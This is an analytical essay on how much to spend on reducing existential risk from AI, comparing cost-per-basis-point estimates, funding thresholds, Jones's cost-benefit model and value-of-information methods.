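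The same builder thought Lewis's result put existential risk work close to global poverty work, though not quite as good, but the table suggests a wider gap. At $100 billion per basis point, Lewis's project saves about one-thirtieth as many lives per pound as the Oxford Prioritisation Project's break-even point requires. Lewis concluded only that the project compares well with healthcare in rich countries and badly with the best global health charities, which is right on those assumptions. Another commenter put the risk from AI at 10%, thought $1 billion could remove 1% of it, and got $125 per life, the same as option A.

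We can learn little about AI from the high figures from AI Impacts, because governments spend money on climate change mostly to prevent harms far short of extinction, and a complete solution costs more than first steps in a neglected field, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The 2026 calculator is about AI, but according to the post presenting it, its answer is very sensitive to some unknown inputs. Commenters discussed how to add the chance that safety work does harm, and one pointed out that the post cited a forecast that probably did not exist.

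### Estimating the whole field's effect

NunoSempere starts with the whole AI safety field, because the effect of one researcher is too small to picture. The estimate has four inputs:

- The field has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, which is 1 to 200 basis points.
- It contains 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked for 3 to 7 years on average.

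For example, if 2,000 people have worked for five years at a cost of $100,000 each per year, they have cost $1 billion. If they have lowered the risk by 20 basis points, each basis point cost $50 million. The first input matters most, since its highest value is 200 times its lowest.

SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned the work, thought the field might have achieved more than this, with fewer people and shorter careers, which would lower the cost per basis point. It also thought each person might cost more, which would raise the cost per basis point. The calculation leaves out any harm the field has done, and NunoSempere notes that safety advocates may have drawn attention to how powerful AI could become. The result is also an average over past work. NunoSempere argues that MATS, the research fellowship, is probably at least as cost-effective as this average because it selects unusually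 talented people. That is plausible, but the audit of training programmes found that MATS has not published a comparison group.

Such a wide range is hard to summarise in one number. NunoSempere's model gives a median of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of $94 billion. The mean is so high because the field achieves almost nothing in some runs, which makes the cost per basis point in those runs enormous.

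A simpler case shows why that mean is the wrong one to use. Suppose spending $100 million has an equal chance of reducing risk by 1 basis point or by 0.01 basis points. The cost per basis point is then either $100 million or $10 billion, with a mean of about $5 billion. But the expected reduction is 0.505 basis points, so the funder pays $198 million per expected basis point. Someone with a fixed sum to spend should use the $198 million figure, because it is the cost divided by the average effect.

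NunoSempere's table also gives the average effect, 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. Lewis's average has the same problem. In that model, $1 billion saves an expected 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 per life-year, much less than the published mean of $9,200.

### What threshold applies?

AI safety has no official cost-effectiveness threshold like NICE's. Proposed figures range from about $5 million to more than $70 billion per basis point of risk reduction. NunoSempere suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people answering three different questions.

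| Question | Calculation for one basis point | Most that a funder should pay | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the lives worth? | 800,000 lives × $10 million | $8 trillion | Whether a rich society should spend the money at all |
| What would it cost to save as many lives through global health charities? | 800,000 lives × $5,000 | $4 billion | Whether a donor should choose AI safety over bed nets |
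| What is the cheapest reduction in risk that the money could buy? | Cost of the best alternative project | Perhaps $5 million to $1 billion | Which AI safety project to choose |

NunoSempere uses headphones to illustrate the difference between what something is worth and what one should pay for it. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in mental health and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish. In the same way, a funder who values a basis point of risk reduction at trillions of dollars should still refuse to pay $1 billion for it if another project offers the same reduction for $50 million.

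Most of the proposed figures fit one of the last two rows. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested $3.5 billion, the cost of saving 700,000 lives at $5,000 each. NunoSempere's own earlier answer, more than $70 billion, started from a similar price but also counted people in later years, at a discount. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave a figure of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point. It was also meant to set a bar that would beat global development. At that price, saving each existing life costs $25,000, so the spending beats GiveWell's charities only if future generations count too.

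The lower figures concern the price of reducing risk. Another forum contributor, Linch, suggested $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. NunoSempere calculated a stricter threshold of $5.4 million per basis point, the price at which funders could remove all existential risk with the money they have. NunoSempere assumed that they have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk is between 7% and 30%. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, for instance, they could spend $5 million on each of 1,800 basis points.

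NunoSempere suggests that funders enthusiastically fund anything below $5.4 million. That seems sensible, but the figure is not evidence that any project costs so little. The threshold also depends on the budget, so it would double if funders' wealth doubled.

At the other extreme, NunoSempere calculated the most that anyone should pay to reduce the risk by one basis point. The calculation is based on the largest project humanity could manage, in which 10 million to 100 million people would work for 5 to 50 years and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. If 30 million people worked for 16 years at $60,000 a year each, the project would cost about $29 trillion, or $2.9 billion per basis point. The model's central result is similar, at about $3 billion. NunoSempere admits that a small donor could in principle value the future enough to pay more, but a higher price suggests that the approach could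 never solve the problem, even with the whole world's help.

Lewis's project fails this test because, at $100 billion per basis point, it costs more than 30 times NunoSempere's maximum. It is still more cost-effective than some healthcare in rich countries, so a health ministry could reasonably consider it, but a foundation that specialises in existential risk should look for something cheaper.

A funder choosing between AI safety projects needs a more practical benchmark than either extreme. GiveWell has compared charities with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people and can absorb a lot of money without becoming much less effective. NunoSempere considered using the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, but rejected it because its returns diminish quickly and its results vary from year to year. Technical safety research of the kind MATS supports seemed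 a better benchmark, with a median cost of $26.7 million per basis point.

By that standard, the funder should not build even option A, the smallest version of the invented institute, because it costs $100 million per basis point. Yet option A is 40 times as cost-effective as global health charities. A donor who believed all these numbers should fund more research fellowships, rather than the institute or bed nets, until the fellowships' returns fell.

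Donors have little published information on which projects are most cost-effective. A 2025 discussion, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, explored why nobody does for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said in that discussion that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates.

### Is a life worth $10 million or $5,000?

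The gap between the value of a statistical life and the cost of saving a life through charity causes much of the confusion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) argues that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised the paper in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). A commenter on the summary objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less than $10 million, so the same money would do far more good if given to those charities.

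Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The $10 million reflects what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The $5,000 is the cost of saving a child in a poor country, not the value of the child's life, and it is low because cheap ways of preventing deaths there, such as bed nets, still lack funding.

Which figure to use depends on whose money it is and whom it is meant to help. When the US government decides whether to protect Americans, it compares the cost with $10 million per American life. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible anywhere compares the cost with $5,000. Option A passes both tests if it lowers the risk by one basis point, but not if the effect is a thousand times smaller:

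| Reduction in risk from A | Cost per American life saved (340 million people) | Below $10 million? | Cost per life saved worldwide (8 billion people) | Below $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | $2,900 | Yes | $125 | Yes |
| 0.001 basis points | $2.9 million | Yes | $125,000 | No |

With the smaller effect, the government could justify paying for A, while the donor should buy bed nets. Newberry's estimate for past asteroid detection, $31,600 per life, also falls between the government's threshold and the donor's. It is far below the $9 million that US agencies would pay and about nine times Newberry's $3,500 estimate for the best charities.

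A similar gap separates the value of a statistical life from the thresholds that health systems use. A value of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 per life-year, several times NICE's threshold. The gap can be narrower. *Preparing for a "dirty bomb" attack*, a study of medical stockpiles, made the same conversion with two German estimates of the value of a statistical life. The higher estimate of €4.5 million gave about €112,000 per life-year, and the lower estimate of €1.6 million gave about €41,000, close to the range NICE used at the time.

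A government that accepts a value of $10 million per life still needs to know how much its spending would reduce the risk. Another commenter on the summary of Jones's paper asked what the paper assumed about this, and worried that spending $100 billion a year badly could be more dangerous than spending nothing.

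## How much spending does standard cost-benefit analysis justify?

A government can use cost per basis point to rank AI safety projects, but not to decide how much to spend on AI safety in total. That decision requires comparing lower risk with other uses of the money, such as roads, hospitals and tax cuts. Several economists have therefore expressed the risk in monetary terms. US agencies have an official dollar value for a life, though not for a basis point of risk.

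Reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) prevents 34,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, which is worth $340 billion at $10 million per death prevented. A US government that cared only about Americans should keep reducing the risk until the next basis point would cost more than $340 billion. Its total budget depends on how quickly the cost per basis point rises as it reduces the risk further, which economists have had to guess.

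### Jones's rough figure

To work out a total budget, Jones (2025) imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and safety for a single period. At the end of that period, either AI kills everyone or people live out their normal lives. Spending more on safety means consuming less now but having a better chance of surviving. The person gives no weight to anyone else, including future generations.

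The best amount of safety spending is the point at which another dollar for safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones suggests an elasticity of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

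Suppose, for example, that the person spends $1,000 on safety and considers adding 1%, or $10. With an elasticity of 0.01, the extra $10 lowers the 1% risk by a ten-thousandth of its size, or one chance in a million. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10. The benefit of the extra spending equals its cost, so $1,000 is the right amount to spend, which is 1.8% of $56,000.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the 0.3% counts people who died despite the precautions, not the deaths the precautions prevented. Jones also notes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

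### The response curve

The rough figure treats the elasticity as fixed, but it should change as spending rises. Jones therefore also assumes a response curve with two inputs for effectiveness:

risk = starting risk × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, ξ is the fraction of that removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and *n* is the amount spent, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's baseline, the starting risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and the period lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%.

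With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how the result changes when one input changes at a time. As a check on these results, the last column gives the total spending per person, at $56,000 a year, divided by the fall in that person's risk of death.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk afterwards | Cost per life saved |
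|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% | $27 million |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $42 million |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $16 million |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50 million |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $54 million |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | $16 million |
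| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | $21 million |
| The period lasts 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | $21 million |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | $30 million |

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. But every policy in the table costs more per life saved than the $10 million Jones assumes a life is worth. In the baseline, each person gives up 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000, to lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000.

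### Ten years of spending

The discrepancy comes from the length of the period. Jones derives a condition for when the best amount to spend is zero:

ξ × years in the period × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline it is about 0.6, after allowing for discounting and the ten years of life people will already have used up. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the starting risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

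Spending for ten years removes more risk than spending for one year, but costs ten times as much. Jones's condition includes ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. If both sides cover ten years, the "10" cancels out, the baseline gives about 0.3 instead of 3 (0.42 without Jones's approximation for ξ), and the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero.

With this correction and Jones's other baseline inputs, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. A risk of about 2.6% justifies spending 1% of GDP a year. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk, which are the amounts Jones gives for risks of 0.5% and 1%.

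Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10%, and thinks the danger will come within a decade, can therefore still reach Jones's conclusion, but not someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%. The correction also affects Jones's Monte Carlo runs, which use the same equation, and the rough figure of 1.8%, because the $1,000 is a total for the whole period. Over ten years, it comes to $100 per American per year, or $34 billion a year for the country.

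### Guessing what the money achieves

Jones did not estimate φ or ξ from data. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks next to the elasticity of 0.01. He thought it was less clear what the investment would consist of than it had been for Covid. He also pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself, so a government may not be able to choose its safety spending separately from the speed of progress.

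The starting risk is also an assumption. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans, without examining whether it would have reasons to help them. An analyst who accepts this objection can use a lower starting risk, but should still include the risk that people misuse AI.

Jones's baseline uses a very pessimistic assumption about how much safety spending reduces risk. It implies that the first basis point of risk reduction would cost about $830 billion, more than twice what it is worth to Americans. Apart from the upper part of AI Impacts' range, every estimate in the previous section's table is lower, most by a factor of thousands.

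The first basis point probably costs much less than $830 billion, but the cost of later ones could rise quickly. Suppose the first costs $100 million, like option A, and the US keeps buying until the next would cost more than $340 billion.

| Each basis point costs | Basis points bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much as the one before | 4 | $110 billion |
| Twice as much as the one before | 12 | $410 billion |
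| 1.5 times as much as the one before | 21 | $1 trillion |

These growth rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one. If the first basis point really costs $100 million, the case for buying it is overwhelming, but a government can't tell from that figure whether to stop spending at $100 billion or $1 trillion.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks what risk a government should accept in return for faster growth. It compares two futures. In the first, there is no transformative AI (AI that does all economically valuable work better than humans), and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, there is transformative AI, and consumption grows by 30% a year, but the AI might kill everyone at the start. The paper discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year.

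The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When risk aversion is above 1, even unlimited consumption has a limited value. At a risk aversion of 1.5, faster growth adds little, so the planner will accept almost no risk for it. Doubling the growth rate from 20% to 40% raises the acceptable risk only from 0.25% to 0.30%.

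The 0.28% figure also depends on how much better than death the model assumes life is today. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. The usual estimate for the United States, which Houlden used in his summary of Jones's earlier paper, is about six. Adjusting the model to match six raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

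Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk if society builds the AI anyway. They consider a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks. In the central example, with 30% growth, they would give up 25%. This result is more robust, since using the standard value of life lowers the 25% only to about 20%.

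But these percentages are the most that people would pay for complete safety, which isn't available. The model has no equivalent of Jones's φ and ξ, so it can't show how much spending would be worthwhile if it removed only part of the risk. Giving up 25% of consumption is also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30% a year, it sets people back by only about a year.

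### Does the case depend on future generations?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, and that this already supports spending much more than they do now. Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government shouldn't base its policy on this argument, because many citizens reject its premise and following it consistently would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

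Their example is a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume that it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. They then make several cautious assumptions:

- If 5 billion of 9 billion people die, each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 expected lives among 330 million Americans.
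- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The programme passes even if the government counts only the benefits to Americans alive today, which are about 80% of the total. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 50 basis points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. They also try a health-style threshold of $100,000 per QALY, at which the 10-basis-point reduction is worth $412 billion and the programme would only just pass.

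The 10 basis points are a judgement about the whole programme. Shulman and Thornley illustrate it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and say it seems plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Most of the money would go to pandemics, with only up to $10 billion over the decade for AI. If 10 basis points are worth $646 billion, each is worth about $65 billion, so the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.15 basis points. That seems a reasonable bet, but it supports spending only about $1 billion a year on AI, far less than 1% of GDP.

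*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%. Removing 1% of that risk, or 0.73 basis points, would be worth about $8.4 billion to the United States, or $300 million a year. This estimate is low partly because it counts only the minimum number of deaths, a tenth of the population. The tournament's AI experts put the risk at 5%, which would raise the value to nearly $60 billion. The writer had not checked the calculations. A commenter said they had never seen a calculation like this used to justify a grant for reducing existential risk.

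### Adding concern for strangers

Jones's selfish American would give nothing to save a stranger, but real governments do. A 2026 extension of Jones's model uses foreign aid to estimate how much people care about others. In this version, people divide their income between consumption, life-saving aid and AI safety. To be consistent, a country that pays to save strangers through aid must also value their lives when it sets its spending on AI safety, which would protect all 8 billion people. Adding this concern raises optimal spending on AI safety from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

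The argument for consistency is sound, but aid budgets are an unstable measure of concern for strangers. According to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to 0.26% of their combined national income. It would be odd if those cuts made AI safety less valuable. Governments also give aid for diplomatic reasons, although the extension tries to allow for this by counting only aid meant to save lives. The extension's 4% builds on Jones's 1.8%, so it too is better read as a total for the whole period, or about 0.4% a year over a decade.

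### Using a price for small risks on large ones

Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies that value to a risk 100 times as large and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than most Americans earn in a year. Someone who has already paid $50,000 has given up most of a year's consumption and will value each remaining dollar much more highly.

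Jones's model allows for this, since consumption becomes more valuable as people give up more of it. With its assumptions about consumption, what someone would pay to remove a 1% risk of death depends on how long they have to pay:

| How they pay | Total payment |
|---|---|
| At the same price per unit as for a tiny risk | $100,000 |
| Over ten years | $85,000 |
| Within one year | $36,000 |

The standard price is therefore a fair approximation for a decade of spending on a 1% risk, but it greatly overstates what people could pay in an emergency. It would also be less reliable for a 10% risk, since it would value eliminating that risk at $1 million per person.

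There are also reasons to think that $10 million per life could be too low. People's income limits what they can pay to avoid a risk, but not what they could demand for accepting it. If AI companies impose the risk on everyone else, the larger amount people could demand may be the fairer measure. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the deaths of all individuals. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason to think it is worse: a family can survive one member's death by having children, but nothing comparable protects humanity. These arguments don't give an analyst a number to use instead.

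### Could anyone spend that much?

One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion. That would pay for more than 1.9 million researchers a year at $150,000 each, while NunoSempere's highest estimate of the size of the AI safety field was 10,000 people. The sum is also slightly more than all US private investment in AI in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion. A government that tried to spend this much at once would mostly raise salaries and fund weak projects.

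However, the money wouldn't all have to go to researchers. Some could buy computing power for safety research, which Gan models as a share of each company's total. A country could also accept the cost as lost output, as countries did during the pandemic. A pause in AI development that lowered GDP by 1% would cost the same as $290 billion of research, but it wouldn't require any new researchers. The limit on hiring is therefore a good objection to a huge research budget, but not to costly regulation. An analyst would need separate evidence on how much regulation lowers the risk.

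### Paying to prevent several catastrophes

A country also faces risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that it can't evaluate each large prevention project separately. Each may pass a cost-benefit test alone, but paying for all of them can make people so much poorer that they would no longer want every project. The best policy may then be to prevent some catastrophes and accept the risk of others.

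Suppose five projects each cost 15% of income. Paying for all of them would leave people with a quarter of their consumption, and in Jones's model another dollar of consumption would then be worth 16 times as much as before. A project whose benefits were three times its cost when considered alone would now be worth far less than it cost. If each project cost only 0.1% of income, paying for all five would raise the value of another dollar by just 1%, and a government could safely evaluate each project separately. The effect therefore matters for spending as large as Jones's 15.8%, but hardly at all for today's budgets.

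Other catastrophic risks also reduce the value of preventing an AI disaster, since someone who would have died in it may die in a pandemic instead. Jones argues that this has little effect on the results if the other risks are small.

### What do funders spend now?

Estimates of current spending differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they cover different years and kinds of funding. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* estimates global spending at just over $100 million in 2024. The foreign-aid extension estimates US spending at $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

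The most detailed figures for 2026 come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists the main philanthropic funders. Its entries add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, Longview Philanthropy for $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some grants appear twice because one funder gave money to another. A version on Manifund, a funding platform, lists an expected $200 million from Longview, which would lower the total to about $1.6 billion.

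Both versions leave out governments, investors and AI companies' own safety teams. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The true total for 2026 is therefore probably well above $1.8 billion. Philanthropy for strictly defined safety work could also grow to $6.84 billion a year, according to *AI safety philanthropic capital*, but this projection depends almost entirely on the OpenAI Foundation's shares and the wealth of Anthropic's founders.

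The table compares the main estimates with the $1.8 billion, although that money comes from donors worldwide and the estimates cover only the United States.

| Estimate | Spending per year | Compared with $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, as published (1% risk) | $4.6 trillion | 2,500 times |
| Jones's baseline with ten years of costs, 5% risk | $2.4 trillion | 1,300 times |
| Jones's baseline with ten years of costs, 1% risk | Nothing | None |
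| Jones's rough figure, as published | $520 billion | 290 times |
| Jones's rough figure, spread over ten years | $34 billion | 19 times |
| AI share of Shulman and Thornley's programme | Up to $1 billion | About half |

Philanthropists may already be spending more on AI safety than Shulman and Thornley's programme would. Shulman and Thornley proposed that sum as part of a package and did not claim that it was the maximum worth spending. At a value of $340 billion per basis point of risk reduction, the next $10 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least about 0.03 basis points.

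## What can sensitivity analysis tell us when the inputs are guesses?

Jones's model can justify spending trillions of dollars a year on AI safety or spending nothing, depending on the starting risk and how an analyst counts the costs. Health economists rarely face uncertainty this large, but they have standard ways to measure how much uncertainty matters.

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how the result changes. This identifies the inputs that matter most, but it doesn't show what happens when several inputs are wrong at once. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies them all together. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. NICE has required drug companies to do this kind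 of analysis since 2004, according to *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis* (Adalsteinsson and Toumi, 2013).

Suppose the hypothetical cancer drug still costs an extra £24,000 per patient, but its benefit is estimated at 0.75 QALYs with a standard error of 0.2. The analyst draws many possible values for the benefit from this distribution. To find the net benefit in money for each draw, the analyst multiplies the QALYs by the threshold and subtracts the cost. At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, a draw of 0.9 QALYs has a net benefit of £7,500, and a draw of 0.5 has a net benefit of −£6,500.

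The net benefit is positive in 63% of draws at a threshold of £35,000, but only 15% at £25,000. NICE asks for both percentages. A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve shows the probability of a positive net benefit at every possible threshold.

If the NHS buys the drug at the higher threshold, there is a 37% chance that this is a mistake. More research could prevent that, and value of information analysis estimates how much the research would be worth. On current evidence, buying the drug has an average net benefit of £2,250 per patient. If the NHS could learn the true effect first and buy the drug only when the net benefit was positive, the average would rise to about £4,060. The difference, about £1,800 per patient, is the expected value of perfect information. For 1,000 patients a year over five years, that comes to £9 million, the most that any study of the drug's effect could be worth.

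Dutch guidelines require this value-of-information calculation whenever the probability that a treatment is cost-effective is below 100%, according to *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*. The value of information depends on the decision as well as the uncertainty. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes what someone does.

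### A programme with a one-in-three chance of being worth its cost

Suppose a funder is considering a $100 million alignment programme and will pay up to $100 million per basis point of catastrophic risk reduced. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than one basis point. The funder thinks the effect is between 0.01 and 10 basis points but has little idea where in that range, and so uses a log-uniform distribution. This makes each tenfold range equally likely, so there is a one-in-three chance each that the effect is between 0.01 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 1, or between 1 and 10 basis points.

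The median effect is 0.32 basis points, well short of one. But the mean is 1.45, so the programme has an average net benefit of $45 million, even though it has only a one-in-three chance of being worth its cost.

The mean is much higher than the median because the effect can't be far below 0.32 basis points but can be far above it. Half of the expected reduction in risk comes from the 10% of draws above 5 basis points. The mean is the right figure for a funder who wants the largest expected reduction. A funder who backed 100 such programmes, with independent effects, would expect about 67 of them to be poor value, but would also expect the 100 together to lower the risk by about 145 basis points for $10 billion, or $69 million per basis point.

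The mean cost per basis point across draws would be $1.45 billion, but that figure is misleading because, as with NunoSempere's mean, a few draws with tiny effects dominate it.

The same gap between averages appears in estimates of the risk itself. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates splits the path to catastrophe into steps, draws a probability for each from survey answers, and multiplies them. One low answer is enough to make the product small, so more than half of the draws give a risk below 3%. Bates's best estimate, 1.6%, is much lower than the ordinary average because it is a type of geometric mean, which gives very low draws a lot of influence. A funder needs the ordinary average to calculate expected lives saved, because safety work can prevent the most deaths in the draws where the risk is high.

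The programme's acceptability curve rises slowly, because the effect is so uncertain:

| Threshold per basis point | Chance the programme is worth its cost | Average net benefit | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | −$86 million | $0 |
| $50 million | 23% | −$28 million | $35 million |
| $100 million | 33% | +$45 million | $52 million |
| $300 million | 49% | +$334 million | $37 million |
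| $1 billion | 67% | +$1.3 billion | $20 million |

Information is most valuable when the decision is close. At a threshold of $10 million, the programme is never worth its cost, so more information wouldn't change the decision. At $1 billion, the funder should probably go ahead even without more information.

At the original threshold of $100 million, a study that correctly established whether the effect is above one basis point would be worth $52 million, even if it didn't measure the effect exactly. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about $22 million, and one that was right 70% of the time would be worth about $8 million. Below about 65%, a study would be worth nothing, because the possible benefits are so large that the funder should go ahead even after a discouraging result.

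Researchers can estimate how accurate a planned drug trial will be from its size and from similar trials. They can't do this for a study of how alignment work affects catastrophic risk, because no such study has been checked against the truth. The $52 million is therefore an upper limit on what the study is worth, and the actual value could be close to zero.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and the value of information

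Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, adapted value-of-information analysis to global catastrophic risks. The usual calculation requires a monetary value for preventing a catastrophe, and published values range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett instead asks how much a funder could spend on research before researching and then acting became less cost-effective than acting without the research.

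Suppose the best option on current evidence costs $100 million and lowers the risk by one basis point. Research then identifies another option that costs the same but lowers the risk by three basis points. The funder could have spent up to $200 million on that research without paying more than $100 million per basis point overall.

Barrett's example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids with stockpiling a year's food for everyone on Earth. The stockpile would help people survive an asteroid impact, a comet impact or a nuclear war. Barrett ran the model 10,000 times with nuclear war included and 10,000 times without it. This table converts the results to the cost of lowering the yearly risk of catastrophe by one basis point.

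| | Asteroid tracking and deflection | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $7.5 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Cost per basis point, impacts only | $2.5 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Cost per basis point, with nuclear war | $2.5 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Chance of being more cost-effective, impacts only | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of being more cost-effective, with nuclear war | 20% | 80% |

Adding nuclear war reverses the ranking and raises the value of perfect information from $400 million to $2 billion. The $400 million is surprisingly high, since the information has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the choice. That figure probably depends on about ten of the 10,000 draws, in which choosing the wrong project would be extremely costly.

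Barrett describes the numbers as notional and lists several obstacles to covering every global catastrophic risk, including AI:

- Catastrophes can cause or worsen one another, and no model could include all of these interactions.
- The method needs a single cutoff for what counts as a catastrophe, but people disagree about where to put it, and nobody knows how much damage would make civilisation collapse.
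- The equation leaves out budgets and the timing of decisions.
- No single well-funded organisation has the job of reducing all these risks, so nobody is in a position to act on the whole ranking.
- Every input for every risk and every project needs at least a plausible range.

Barrett thinks researchers can overcome these obstacles by starting with a rough model of everything and then using value-of-information analysis to decide which parts to improve. That would work for asteroids, because astronomers can narrow the range by looking for more of them. For AI, the last obstacle is the most serious, because a very wide range makes research look valuable even if no research could narrow it.

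### Jones's 10 million runs

The largest published sensitivity analysis of spending on AI safety is by Jones, who set a range for each of five inputs and drew values at random 10 million times. Every value within a range was equally likely.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0% to 99% |
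| Value of a life | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5 to 20 |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Jones also ran two variants, one with an added future generation the same size as today's population and one with the top of the range for extinction risk raised from 2% to 10%.

| | Average best spending | Runs where the best amount is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP |
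|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Extinction risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

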